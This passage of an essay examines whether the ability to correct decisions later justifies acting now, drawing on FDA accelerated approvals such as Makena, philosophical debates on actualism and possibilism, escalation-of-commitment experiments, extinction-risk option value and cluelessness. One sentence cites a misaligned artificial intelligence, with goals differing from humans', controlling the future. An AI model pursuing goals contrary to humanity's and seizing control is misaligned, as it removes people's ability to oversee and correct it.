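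Some doctors changed their prescribing before the regulator acted. The company told the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since the trial was published. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes a similar fall for some cancer drugs after bad results. When the people using a product can see the evidence and have alternatives, they can make part of the correction without an official decision.

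Makena's withdrawal was also unusually slow. Perrone (2023), in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention*, calls it the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market, because earlier companies had agreed to withdraw theirs. Eli Lilly withdrew the cancer drug Lartruvo two and a half years after approval, according to Citeline's *A Successful Failure*. Pepaxto, another cancer drug, left the market in less than eight months, after trial data pointed to more deaths among patients taking it, BioWorld reports. How long a withdrawal takes thus seems to depend heavily on whether the company resists, and perhaps on whether the trial finds more deaths or only a lack of benefit.

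### The reform of 2022

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it approves a drug. It also set up a faster withdrawal procedure, made companies report on their trials every 180 days, and created a council inside the FDA to oversee the programme. The faster procedure did not apply to Makena, because that case had already begun.

Some evidence supports starting trials early. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, uses with a trial already running at approval took a median of 2.78 years to convert, against 5.59 years for the others. That gap may overstate the effect of a legal requirement, since companies probably start sooner when they are confident. About four fifths of the converted uses already had a trial running, so the rule changes little for most drugs. It would have made no difference to Makena, whose trial had started 15 months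 before approval. In later guidance, the FDA also asks for a realistic completion date and evidence of progress towards it.

Experts disagreed about whether the reform would have helped in that case. Joseph Ross of Yale told Craven that it made such delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer, said in effect that the FDA could still approve a drug on weak evidence out of a wish to help, and that withdrawal would still take a long time. After the FDA formally withdrew Pepaxto, the law firm Troutman (2024) came to a similar view. It expected the new procedure to improve the record of a decision more than to change the decision.

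The Inspector General's January 2025 review supports Aaron's worry about the approvals. It examined 24 drugs and found serious concerns about three: Makena, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and eteplirsen, which treats a fatal muscle disease. The reviewers chose ten of the 24 because people they interviewed had named them as worrying, so three in 24 is not the programme's failure rate.

Eteplirsen shows how one unchecked approval can lead to others. The FDA approved it in 2016, over its own review team's objections, because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was unfinished when the Inspector General reported. Meanwhile, the FDA approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate measure, and a reviewer who doubted the evidence for one of them felt bound by the earlier decisions. Withdrawing eteplirsen now would call the other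 three into question, so its approval is entrenched even without lobbying by companies.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its new council. The FDA disagreed, and OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The council can still give advice, but no rule set in advance requires anyone to consult it.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues, writing for a research institute that assesses the value of drugs, are more positive about the reforms. In their 15 interviews, companies, insurers, patient groups and experts mostly thought the reforms were producing evidence faster without holding back promising drugs. These are opinions, and it is too early to measure the effect on drugs approved since 2022.

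The withdrawals of 2026 don't settle the question either. In January, the FDA withdrew its approval of the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq, less than 27 months after granting it (Pharma Now, *FDA Withdraws Ixchiq Chikungunya Vaccine Accelerated Approval, Updating Infectious Disease AA Registry*, 2026). In September, it withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a trial failed to show longer survival. Another use remains approved (Attobrah, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026).

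### What patients gained

Waiting for full trials would also have led to deaths. Accelerated approval gave patients faster access to early HIV drugs and later to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. If regulators had withheld those drugs, no later correction could have helped the patients who died before the trials ended.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examine about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who received cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020, for 90 uses. These patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, or about five months each on average, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. But fewer than half received a drug that lengthened life, and 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn. Three approvals, for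 melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain.

A programme like this can be worth having even if many of its individual approvals are mistakes, because a few large successes can outweigh the failures. This is a stronger defence than the FDA's ability to withdraw drugs, but it depends on knowing roughly how often the drugs work. It also doesn't show that the FDA needed to accept so many weak candidates. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees thought that a large effect on the surrogate predicted success. If they are right, a stricter FDA might have kept most of the gain and approved fewer failures.

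### Harms outside the trial

Drug regulators are unusually well placed to correct mistakes. They decide beforehand what to measure, a placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug, and one agency can end sales. Patients can also usually stop taking the drug. Where harm is diffuse and there is no comparison group, it is likely to be harder to detect. How long officials will take to act is also harder to predict, because a visible disaster might move them faster than a useless injection did.

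Even a confirmatory trial that finishes on time can miss harms it was not designed to detect. In 2022, Caitlin Murphy and colleagues reported more cancer among people whose mothers had received Makena's active ingredient during pregnancy. The FDA's drug centre considered the finding uncertain but would not dismiss it, and speakers at the hearing recalled DES, a drug that had caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it while pregnant. Makena's trial followed babies only as newborns, so it could not have detected such an effect. If the risk is real, the withdrawal protected later pregnancies but did nothing for the children already exposed, the oldest of whom were then about twelve.

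## Relying on what later decision-makers will do

Someone who approved Makena because the FDA could always withdraw it would have overestimated how quickly the agency would do so. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated the related question of whether people deciding what to do now should count on what they could do later or on what they would actually do.

### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best-qualified person, to review a book. The best outcome is for Procrastinate to accept and write the review, and the worst is to accept and never write it. If Procrastinate declines, someone else will write a slightly worse review. Procrastinate is able to write the review but, after accepting, would keep putting it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism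 in Ethics* (2019) credits the first version of the case to Holly Goldman in 1978.

Possibilists say that Procrastinate should accept. They hold that a person should do whatever belongs to the best series of actions open to them over the rest of their life, and Procrastinate's best series begins with accepting. Actualists compare what would in fact happen after each choice, so they say that Procrastinate should decline.

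"Act now, correct later" can have the same structure. In the two-decade example, acting is worth 12.5 if people stop after bad news and 5 if they don't, while waiting is worth 10. A possibilist uses the 12.5 and acts, while an actualist who expects nobody to stop uses the 5 and waits. If people would stop with probability q, acting is worth 5 + 7.5q, which is more than waiting only if q is above two thirds.

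The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. Even if somebody's life depended on the review, possibilism would still require Procrastinate to accept, though the review would never get written. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to accept and write, but also a conditional duty to decline, given that the review won't get written. Fred Feldman adds that a friend may have to give Procrastinate false advice. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what adults say, the adults should say "left". These replies may save possibilism as a theory of duty, but they largely concede that a policy adviser's recommendations should allow for people not doing their best.

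The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily, because Procrastinate escapes a duty merely by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Simple versions of actualism imply that he should kill one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Similarly, a regulator with a poor record of withdrawing bad drugs would have a reason to approve fewer drugs, including good ones, and could present its failing as prudence.

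Some philosophers take a position in between. Douglas Portmore's "securitism" counts only the later actions that a person can secure now. Procrastinate should accept if a firm decision today would lead to the review being written, and decline if no decision today would have that effect. Timmerman and Cohen keep possibilism for moral duty but add a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. In this practical sense, it can be right to do something morally wrong now to avoid doing something worse later. *Probabilism* offers another solution, for people whose future free choices are still open. Correctability depends on how likely people are to make the correction, so it fits most easily with views that allow for the probability of later choices.

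The dispute matters less when someone else would have to make the correction. Possibilists judge an act by the best that the same person could do afterwards. If a minister approves a scheme that only a successor can cancel, the minister does not have the option of cancelling it, so even a possibilist has to ask what the successor would do. Securitists ask the same question about a person's own later actions when those are beyond the person's present control. A possibilist could count the government as one continuing agent, but that agent's aims might change at every election.

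In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilism permits him to play video games instead, because he could still give the money tomorrow, but actualism requires him to read, because otherwise he won't give it. An agency that expects its future staff to be reluctant to correct a mistake likewise has a reason to pay for monitoring and agree on what will trigger a correction before it acts.

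### Plans that people later abandon

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz explained how a person can make a sensible plan, learn nothing new, and still abandon it. Suppose a minister counts everything that happens after the current year at half its value. If an action proves harmful, correcting it next year would cost 6 and prevent harm of 10 the year after. From today's point of view, both amounts lie in the future, so the correction is worth

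(10 − 6) / 2 = 2,

and the minister sincerely plans to make it. Next year the cost will count in full and the benefit still only at half, so the correction will be worth 5 − 6 = −1. The minister will then put it off, perhaps with a sincere plan to do it the year after.

Strotz wrote that people can handle this inconsistency by binding themselves in advance or by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. Later writers call the second approach sophisticated choice. A sophisticated minister would assume that the correction won't happen unless something changes the incentives. Setting aside 2 this year towards the cost would be enough to change them. The correction would then cost only 4 next year and be worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the minister would make it. If the action is certain to need correcting, the whole arrangement is worth 1 from today's point of view, after subtracting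 the 2 set aside.

Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute person adopts the best plan and carries it out because it was the plan, even if a fresh calculation would favour dropping it. A resolute minister would pay the 6 next year, which is worth 2 from today's point of view, so resolve is better than the fund if it can be relied on. But relying on it means predicting that the minister will be resolute next year, and a successor who never adopted the plan would not have the same reason to carry it out. The fund would influence a successor with the same preferences, because it changes what the correction costs them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit doesn't depend on resolve either, since the regulator never gains by abandoning it.

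### Collingridge's dilemma

Later decision-makers may also face a harder task than the people who promised the correction. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new but can't yet foresee what will need changing. For example, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people know what needs changing, Collingridge argued, change has become slow and expensive.

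Suppose abandoning a technology would prevent 100 units of harm, however long people have used it. The chance that they have discovered the harm rises by ten percentage points a year. The cost of abandoning the technology rises by 15 units a year, as firms and users come to depend on it. After six years, abandoning it costs 90 units and is still worthwhile, but there is only a 60% chance that anyone has discovered the harm. A year later, abandoning it costs 105 units, more than the harm it would prevent. In four cases out of ten, people therefore discover the harm too late for abandoning the technology to be worthwhile.

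The later decision-makers in this example are right to carry on, because entrenchment has made the correction cost more than it would save. Their reason differs from the one a US senator gave in 1981, when he argued that stopping work on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway would waste the funds already invested in it. Past spending is gone whatever people decide, so it matters only if it has changed what they would gain by finishing or lose by stopping.

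The dilemma doesn't always arise. Harm from the swine flu vaccine became apparent within weeks, before much could come to depend on it. Collingridge concluded that people who can't foresee an action's effects should favour options whose errors they would discover quickly and could correct easily. He also concluded that they should keep alternatives available so they can switch. This costs money, since a country that maintains two energy systems loses some of the savings from building only one.

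### Staw's experiments

People may also carry on when stopping would be better. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should receive $10 million. Others learned that a previous officer had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, which showed either that the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined further, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

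Students gave the most money to the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had failed. Staw explained this as self-justification, in which students put in more money to avoid admitting a mistake. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

Later studies only partly support it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation among 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever division was doing better. In the original study, students who made the first choice explained it in writing, but this study left out that step. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed Staw's procedure more closely, with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million they gave, on average,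 to the division that had received the first investment.

| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Responsibility mattered about as much as in the original study. But bad results made people give less, whereas Staw had found that they gave more. Responsibility also had no detectably greater effect after a failure than after a success. Even those who had made the bad choice moved most of the money elsewhere, though they moved $1.4 million less than newcomers did. The newcomers weren't ideal judges either, since they gave less than half the money to a division that had done well under their predecessor.

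*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) reports three experiments with a card game based on poker, in which players could win a cash bonus, whereas Staw's participants had no money at stake. Players were more likely to keep betting after their own earlier bets than after bets the computer had made for them. When the computer had made the earlier bets, they were more likely to give up hands worth continuing. A new person in charge may therefore stop more good programmes as well as more bad ones.

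Replacing the person in charge may achieve little if the newcomer agrees with the original decision. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had not made the original decision, but agreed with it, persisted about as much as those who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the analysis allowed for these preferences. The card-game experiments did find an effect of responsibility, so the explanation for this persistence remains in dispute. Still, ministers and managers often choose successors who share their views.

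The evidence on remedies is also weak. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested Staw's advice to give later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first. Their study, in a working organisation, found support for it only under some conditions. FORRT's replication record *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 study of the same remedy as mixed. Another proposal is to judge managers by how they decide rather than by how things turn out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 attempt to replicate its benefits as failed.

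Other people may even reward escalation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they put more into something they had already invested in. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. An official who persists with a failing scheme may be responding sensibly to what voters and colleagues admire. All these experiments suggest that responsibility is a modest obstacle to correction, but they can't show how large the obstacle is in a ministry, because participants in a short study have no career or reputation to protect.

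### The cases that need correcting

A promise of correction often rests on a general estimate of how well institutions work. Suppose good and bad outcomes are equally likely, and the chance that the people in charge would be able and willing to change course is 100% if the outcome is good and 60% if it is bad. The average is 80%, but the promise should be judged by the 60% figure because good outcomes don't need correcting.

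The difference can reverse a decision. In the two-decade example, acting is worth

5 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 11

to someone who uses the average, which is more than the 10 from waiting. With the correct figure of 60%, it is worth only 9.5.

The average becomes even less informative when bad outcomes are rare. If only one outcome in ten is bad, and the chances of correction are still 100% and 60%, the average rises to 96%. An average of 90% could mean that the bad cases are never corrected.

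The two figures differ whenever the cause of a bad outcome also makes people less likely to correct it. A new industry might do harm partly by corrupting its regulators, or a reform might weaken the courts that would otherwise have stopped it. Because the action damages the institution that would correct it, that institution's past performance is a poor guide. Past corrections can mislead for a similar reason. Withdrawals that drug companies had accepted were little help in predicting how long it would take to withdraw Makena.

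Selection also operates among the bad cases, because some do more harm than others. Suppose nine out of ten bad cases would each do 10 units of harm, all of which officials prevent. The tenth would do 1,000 units, none of which anyone can prevent. Correction works in 90% of these cases but prevents only 90 of 1,090 units of harm, or about 8%. Anyone who uses correctability to calculate expected harm therefore has to weight the cases by how much harm they do.

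### Should humanity survive to decide later?

The selection problem is central to a debate about human extinction. Some people doubt whether humanity's future will be good on the whole, since it could contain an enormous amount of suffering. The philosopher William MacAskill and others have suggested that this uncertainty is a reason to prevent extinction, because later generations may know more and have better values. If they find that expanding into space would do more harm than good, they can choose not to, whereas extinction would permanently remove the choice.

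Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that this gives survival some option value but argue that it is fairly small. Future people would need better values, a better understanding of what colonising space would be like, or more willingness to act on moral reasons to improve on a decision made today. They would need to do well enough on all three to abstain from colonising space. They would have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate well enough that no group colonised space on its own.

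If people who met those conditions did colonise space, they would probably do it fairly decently. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't abstain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from those of humans.

Suppose careful people control half of all possible futures and careless people control the other half. Expansion would turn out badly in a tenth of the careful people's futures, and they would always recognise this and hold back. It would turn out badly in half of the careless people's futures, and they would never hold back. If all the bad outcomes are equally bad, the careful people would prevent only a sixth of the expected harm, even though they control half of the futures.

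Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model, and used it to estimate the option value at 0.07, in arbitrary units, given a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future. If the possible values followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a perfect ability to prevent bad futures would be worth about 0.22, and their estimate would be about a third of that. The result depends heavily on guesses about who will be in charge, and they stress how uncertain it is.

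Critics who give special weight to preventing suffering take the objection further, arguing that if thoughtful, altruistic people who are willing to change their minds control the future, most of the danger has already passed. Even well-meaning people might lose the ability to coordinate once they had settled distant parts of the galaxy. If humanity survives, it could also lose control altogether.

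Defenders of the option-value argument can reasonably reply that careful people could still make serious mistakes, which further reflection might prevent. Such people might also discover something that changes the question, such as suffering elsewhere in the universe that only they could relieve. In that case, abstaining would be a mistake, and extinction would have made it permanent. These replies show that the option is worth something even in futures that are going well, but they don't show that anyone would make the correction in futures that are going badly.

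Another reply is that extinction might not prevent the harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that some other species or an alien civilisation might colonise the same region of space, and would probably have values further from ours. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most of the moral views they consider, but mainly for reasons like this one and because the same efforts often promote peace and cooperation. The critics don't recommend letting humanity die out either. They want some people to work now on preventing the worst futures, because the inhabitants of those futures are unlikely to be able or willing to fix them.

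## Whether correctability can stand in for missing probabilities

Correctability can make up for not knowing whether an action is good, as the strong version of the argument holds, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, an action gains 10 if it is good and does 100 of harm if it is bad. Suppose people can't agree on the probability that it is bad but do agree on an upper limit. The table shows how correctable the action must be to break even if the probability equals that limit.

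| Highest credible chance that the action is bad | Correctability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.989 |
| 99% | 0.999 |

Someone can justify the action without exact figures for the probability of harm or for correctability, as long as they are sure that the probability is at most 50% and correctability is above 0.9. They also need an upper limit on the harm. If the harm could be 1,000, the correctability needed at 50% rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and if nobody knows how large the harm could be, correctability would have to be 1.

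### The regress

The lower limit on correctability is also an estimate, and under deep uncertainty it may be no more reliable than a guess about the action.

Promising to fix the correction process if it fails only postpones the need to estimate how likely correction is to work. Suppose the agency promises to improve its monitoring if it turns out to be inadequate. This second promise depends on someone noticing that the monitoring is missing things, and the likelihood of that has to be estimated too. A third promise to check on the second would raise the same question.

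The regress stops when people know more about the correction than about the outcome. A council that closes a street may have no idea whether trade will fall, but it has reopened streets before and knows that this takes a day. Reopening the street would also stop nearly any harm the closure might cause, such as lost trade, slower ambulances or traffic jams elsewhere, because these all depend on the street staying closed.

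A new drug is a harder case because doctors may know how quickly the body clears it, but not whether any injury will end when exposure does. With DES, the injury outlasted the exposure. A useful test is whether the evidence that a correction works would still hold if the harm came about in a way nobody had thought of. It would for the street, but not for most new chemicals.

### Planning without a forecast

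*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes from the research organisation RAND, describes a method in which planners test each plan in a large number of simulated futures. They look for the conditions in which the plan does badly and revise it so that it fails in fewer futures, rather than looking for the plan that does best in the most likely one.

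Helgeson describes a related method that Casey Brown and colleagues applied in 2012 to a simplified version of Boston's water supply. Their target was a 95% chance of meeting all demand for water in any given year. They used a model to find which combinations of warming and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that target. This divides future climates into two groups, "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge which group the future climate belongs to, rather than forecast it in detail.

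Helgeson points out that this simplicity leaves the planners knowing less about how bad a failure would be, because "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a severe one. To promise that a failure can be corrected later, they need to know the upper limit on the harm.

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method for planning a sequence of measures, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough and which other measures would still be available then. They choose quantities to monitor, called signposts, and set a trigger for starting the next measure.

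Suppose a flood barrier works until the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, planners can wait to start the replacement until the rise reaches 60 centimetres. But if the rise then speeds up to 2 centimetres a year, the old barrier will become inadequate 15 years before the new one is ready. Starting at 30 centimetres would have left enough time even at the faster rate. The planners can choose when to start without a probability for each possible sea level, but they need to know how fast the sea could rise and how long the replacement would take.

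The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, works this way. It sets out alternative ways to protect London, from raising the existing defences to building a new barrier, and the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences. In 2023, after a ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

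This is encouraging evidence for premises 2 and 3, because the agency carried out its review and changed the plan as a result. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, since moving a deadline costs little and most of the building is still to come. The problem also suits the method unusually well. The sea rises slowly, and people have measured the tides there for well over a century. The danger is also well known, which matters because planners can't choose a signpost for a danger they haven't thought of.

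### When free news makes a choice harder

All these plans assume that later knowledge will help. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that it does, under certain conditions. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad*, set out the proof and its limits. Good assumed a person who

- has a precise probability for everything relevant,
- revises these probabilities by the standard rule when news arrives,
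- chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and
- can get the news at no cost, without the news itself changing what any outcome is worth.

For such a person, learning before choosing is never worse on average than choosing without learning, and it is better whenever what they learn might change their choice. The proof uses the same inequality as option value, that picking the best option for each possible finding gives an average result at least as high as picking the single option with the best average.

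In Bradley and Steele's example, a fair coin flip determines whether a marble will come from urn X, which holds only black marbles, or urn Y, which holds only white ones. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. A person who bets without knowing which urn was picked expects to gain 1, but one who can find out before betting will bet only if it is urn X, and so expects to gain 1.5.

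Good's theorem supports looking at results that are already available, but not taking an action to produce new ones, because the action may do harm before the results come in.

The theorem can also fail when people don't have precise probabilities. Many philosophers represent such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how they are divided. Before the person learns which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is exactly one half, because any black marbles missing from one urn must be in the other, so the bet is still worth 1. Once the person learns which urn the marble will come from, whether X or Y, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

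A very cautious person, who judges each option by its lowest expected value, will refuse the bet after hearing the news and gain nothing. Foreseeing this, they would pay up to 1 not to hear it.

Bradley and Steele think paying to avoid free evidence is hard to defend. They prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option that no other option beats under every probability in the set. Under that rule, people may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence but never have to. A person who could be relied on to bet regardless of the news would also lose nothing by hearing it, though this takes the kind of resolve McClennen described.

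Dilation shows that anyone who promises to correct a decision later needs more than new information. Managers might learn which of two processes is at work in a lake but have no idea where either one leads, and so be less able to decide than they were before.

### Effects that nobody can weigh

Philosophers who study cluelessness ask how far this problem extends if people care about all the consequences of their actions. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves begins with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children's lives will affect the world far more than the help did. The effects won't cancel out in practice, because the sum of many independent effects tends to grow with their number.

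Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness is still harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping her. There is no more reason to believe one than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

"Complex" cluelessness is more serious. It arises when people have reasons of different kinds for expecting an action's long-run effects to be better, and for expecting them to be worse, and can't tell how to weigh them. Charities that hand out bednets against malaria save children's lives at a low cost. This may increase the population, or may reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. Here no story has a matching opposite that cancels it out. (A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between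 simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.)

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares donations to two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation could supply a net for about $4.50 and save a young child's life for just under $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spent an average of $7,500 on granting a wish to a seriously ill child. Mogensen argues that the long-run effects of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, such as a tiny change in the risk of human extinction, could outweigh the lives saved, even though it looks like the far better choice.

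Mogensen applies the "maximality rule", under which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment in their set. If even one reasonable assignment favours Make-A-Wish, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets. Mogensen admits nobody can prove that a reasonable person's probabilities are spread that widely, and relies partly on intuition.

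Correction helps with only part of this problem. A bednet charity can check whether families use the nets and whether fewer children die, and change its methods if the results are poor. But it will never get feedback on how its nets affected the population in 2300, so it cannot correct for those effects.

### Leaving it to better-informed successors

Someone in this position might save their money or pay for research, and let wiser people decide later. This is a very pure appeal to correctability, since it commits nobody to any particular action.

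Anthony DiGiovanni argues that it doesn't work. His argument starts from "unawareness", which means that people can't list all the possible outcomes, and that the ones they can name, such as "humans settle other planets", each cover a huge range of different futures. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, quotes its three premises, which are roughly these:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
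2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that vague.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action on impartial grounds. He doesn't recommend inaction either, because its consequences are also unknown. People can still act on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

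He accepts that people with more money and knowledge may find better things to do. But saving and research are actions too, and someone has to compare their consequences from today's point of view. A donor who sets up a fund for the future may inspire others to save money that would have paid for something urgent and very valuable. A researcher who studies one intervention may keep it in mind and later choose it over something better. A commenter in the online discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* adds that a growing fund might attract groups with military and political power.

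DiGiovanni expects these side effects to look like nitpicks. He replies that people give too much weight to the effects they intend, and that unintended effects could easily matter more over the very long run. If his premises are right, this seems hard to answer, because they apply to saving and research too. The premises give no reason against saving or research, but they do imply that the prospect of better-informed successors isn't enough to justify either.

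### Agents with and without feedback

In August 2026, users of the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, discussed replies to this argument. The forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the selected entries to the accompanying essay competition.

One submission, *The Learning Trap*, tests the argument with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the software engineer who submitted it reproduced the results. In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it chooses either a safe option worth zero or one of ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. After each turn with a project, it gets a rough estimate of that project's value. The table shows the average total over 300 runs for three kinds of agent.

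| Agent | Average total |
|---|---|
| Starts with a precise probability for each project's value | 661 |
| Uses a set of probabilities and picks at random among options that no other clearly beats | 670 |
| Uses the same set, but acts only if a project looks good on every probability in it | 0 |

The difference between the first two agents is within the range of chance. The third agent did not act in any run because it had no evidence that any project was good on every probability, and it could get such evidence only by acting. Imprecise probabilities therefore barely reduced the second agent's gains, while the third gained nothing because it treated them as a reason not to act.

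The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions, one of them as harmful as the other is beneficial, and never sees the result. Acting on a best guess then does no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about cases like this.

The essay's reply to him depends on a third model. Staying in a familiar field earns 1 per turn. Entering an unfamiliar one earns 2 per turn if it turns out well, and costs 50 once if it turns out badly, after which the agent goes back to the familiar field. If the agent has T turns in all, entering is better when the chance that it turns out well is above

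51 / (T + 51).

The minimum chance that justifies entering is 51% for 50 turns but only 9% for 500. An agent who can say only that the chance is between 15% and 90% should therefore enter if it has 500 turns, whichever figure in that range is right. The maximality rule gives the same answer, so correction can replace a missing probability here.

It does so because the model assumes nearly everything a defender of correction has to show. The agent learns the truth after one turn and can withdraw completely, and the harm can't exceed 50. If the harm could be 5,000, the threshold for 500 turns would rise from 9% to 91%. The essay replies that a long enough future outweighs any finite harm. This is true in the model, but an agent would need to know that its future was long enough.

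DiGiovanni makes three points in reply:

- He never claimed that people should default to inaction.
- Becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of every consideration that could turn a good action into a bad one, and the model needs the second.
- Nobody knows T.

The last point matters a lot even in the model. At a 15% chance of success, entering is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 289 turns. An agent that thinks it has between 200 and 500 turns can't tell whether to enter.

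The engineer answered that they disagree about the facts, mainly about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less so. He asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. If no observation could do that, better short-term forecasts won't settle the dispute.

### Combining options

The winning essay in the competition, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, doesn't rely on feedback. Suppose a person has no idea whether some claim is true, so their probabilities for it range from below 1% to above 99%. They can save 100 lives if it is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain option at every probability in that range. But tossing a coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation at every probability, so it beats saving one.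 If so, people can sometimes justify a preference on impartial grounds, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong.

Thornley shows that the same reasoning rules out any action that is best on none of a person's probabilities, because some mixture of other actions will always beat it. He recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one of those probabilities.

DiGiovanni and Mogensen judged the competition with Jesse Clifton, another researcher on cluelessness. They found the essay promising, but none of the entries significantly changed their minds. One worry was that an action can be best on one probability and terrible on another, so being best on one is a weak reason to choose it. Thornley's rule narrows the choice, but it doesn't show that an action's harm would be small or that anyone could repair it.

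### Whether the near future is a guide to the far future

Chappell rejects DiGiovanni's argument more directly. He accepts that it is often very hard to tell which action is best, but thinks the claim that nobody could ever form a reasonable judgement is much stronger. He argues that people can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad, and should be more confident of that than of DiGiovanni's three premises taken together. It may be hard to explain how to arrive at a precise probability, but the evidence could still support one probability better than any other.

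He also proposes that an action's visible, short-run value is some guide to its long-run value. Saving a life or helping people pursue their own goals is more likely to do good than harm in the long run. If this is right, correcting an action in response to its visible short-run effects would tend to improve its long-run effects too.

A commenter asks why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over that of someone who weighs the same considerations and concludes that a nuclear war would be good. Chappell replies that every belief rests on judgement at some point, even the belief that the future will resemble the past, so refusing to rely on judgement would lead to radical scepticism. The commenter answers that people have good reason to trust some judgements and not others. Those who thought it safe to jump off cliffs died, so almost everyone alive today knows it is dangerous. Nothing similar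 has tested anyone's judgement about the effects of a nuclear war for the rest of time, including what would happen if the survivors became more peaceful.

Chappell's reply is a strong objection to a demand for proof, but the commenter asks for less. A person who relies on experience to cross a road has a long record of successes and failures to draw on, even if they can't justify relying on experience in general.

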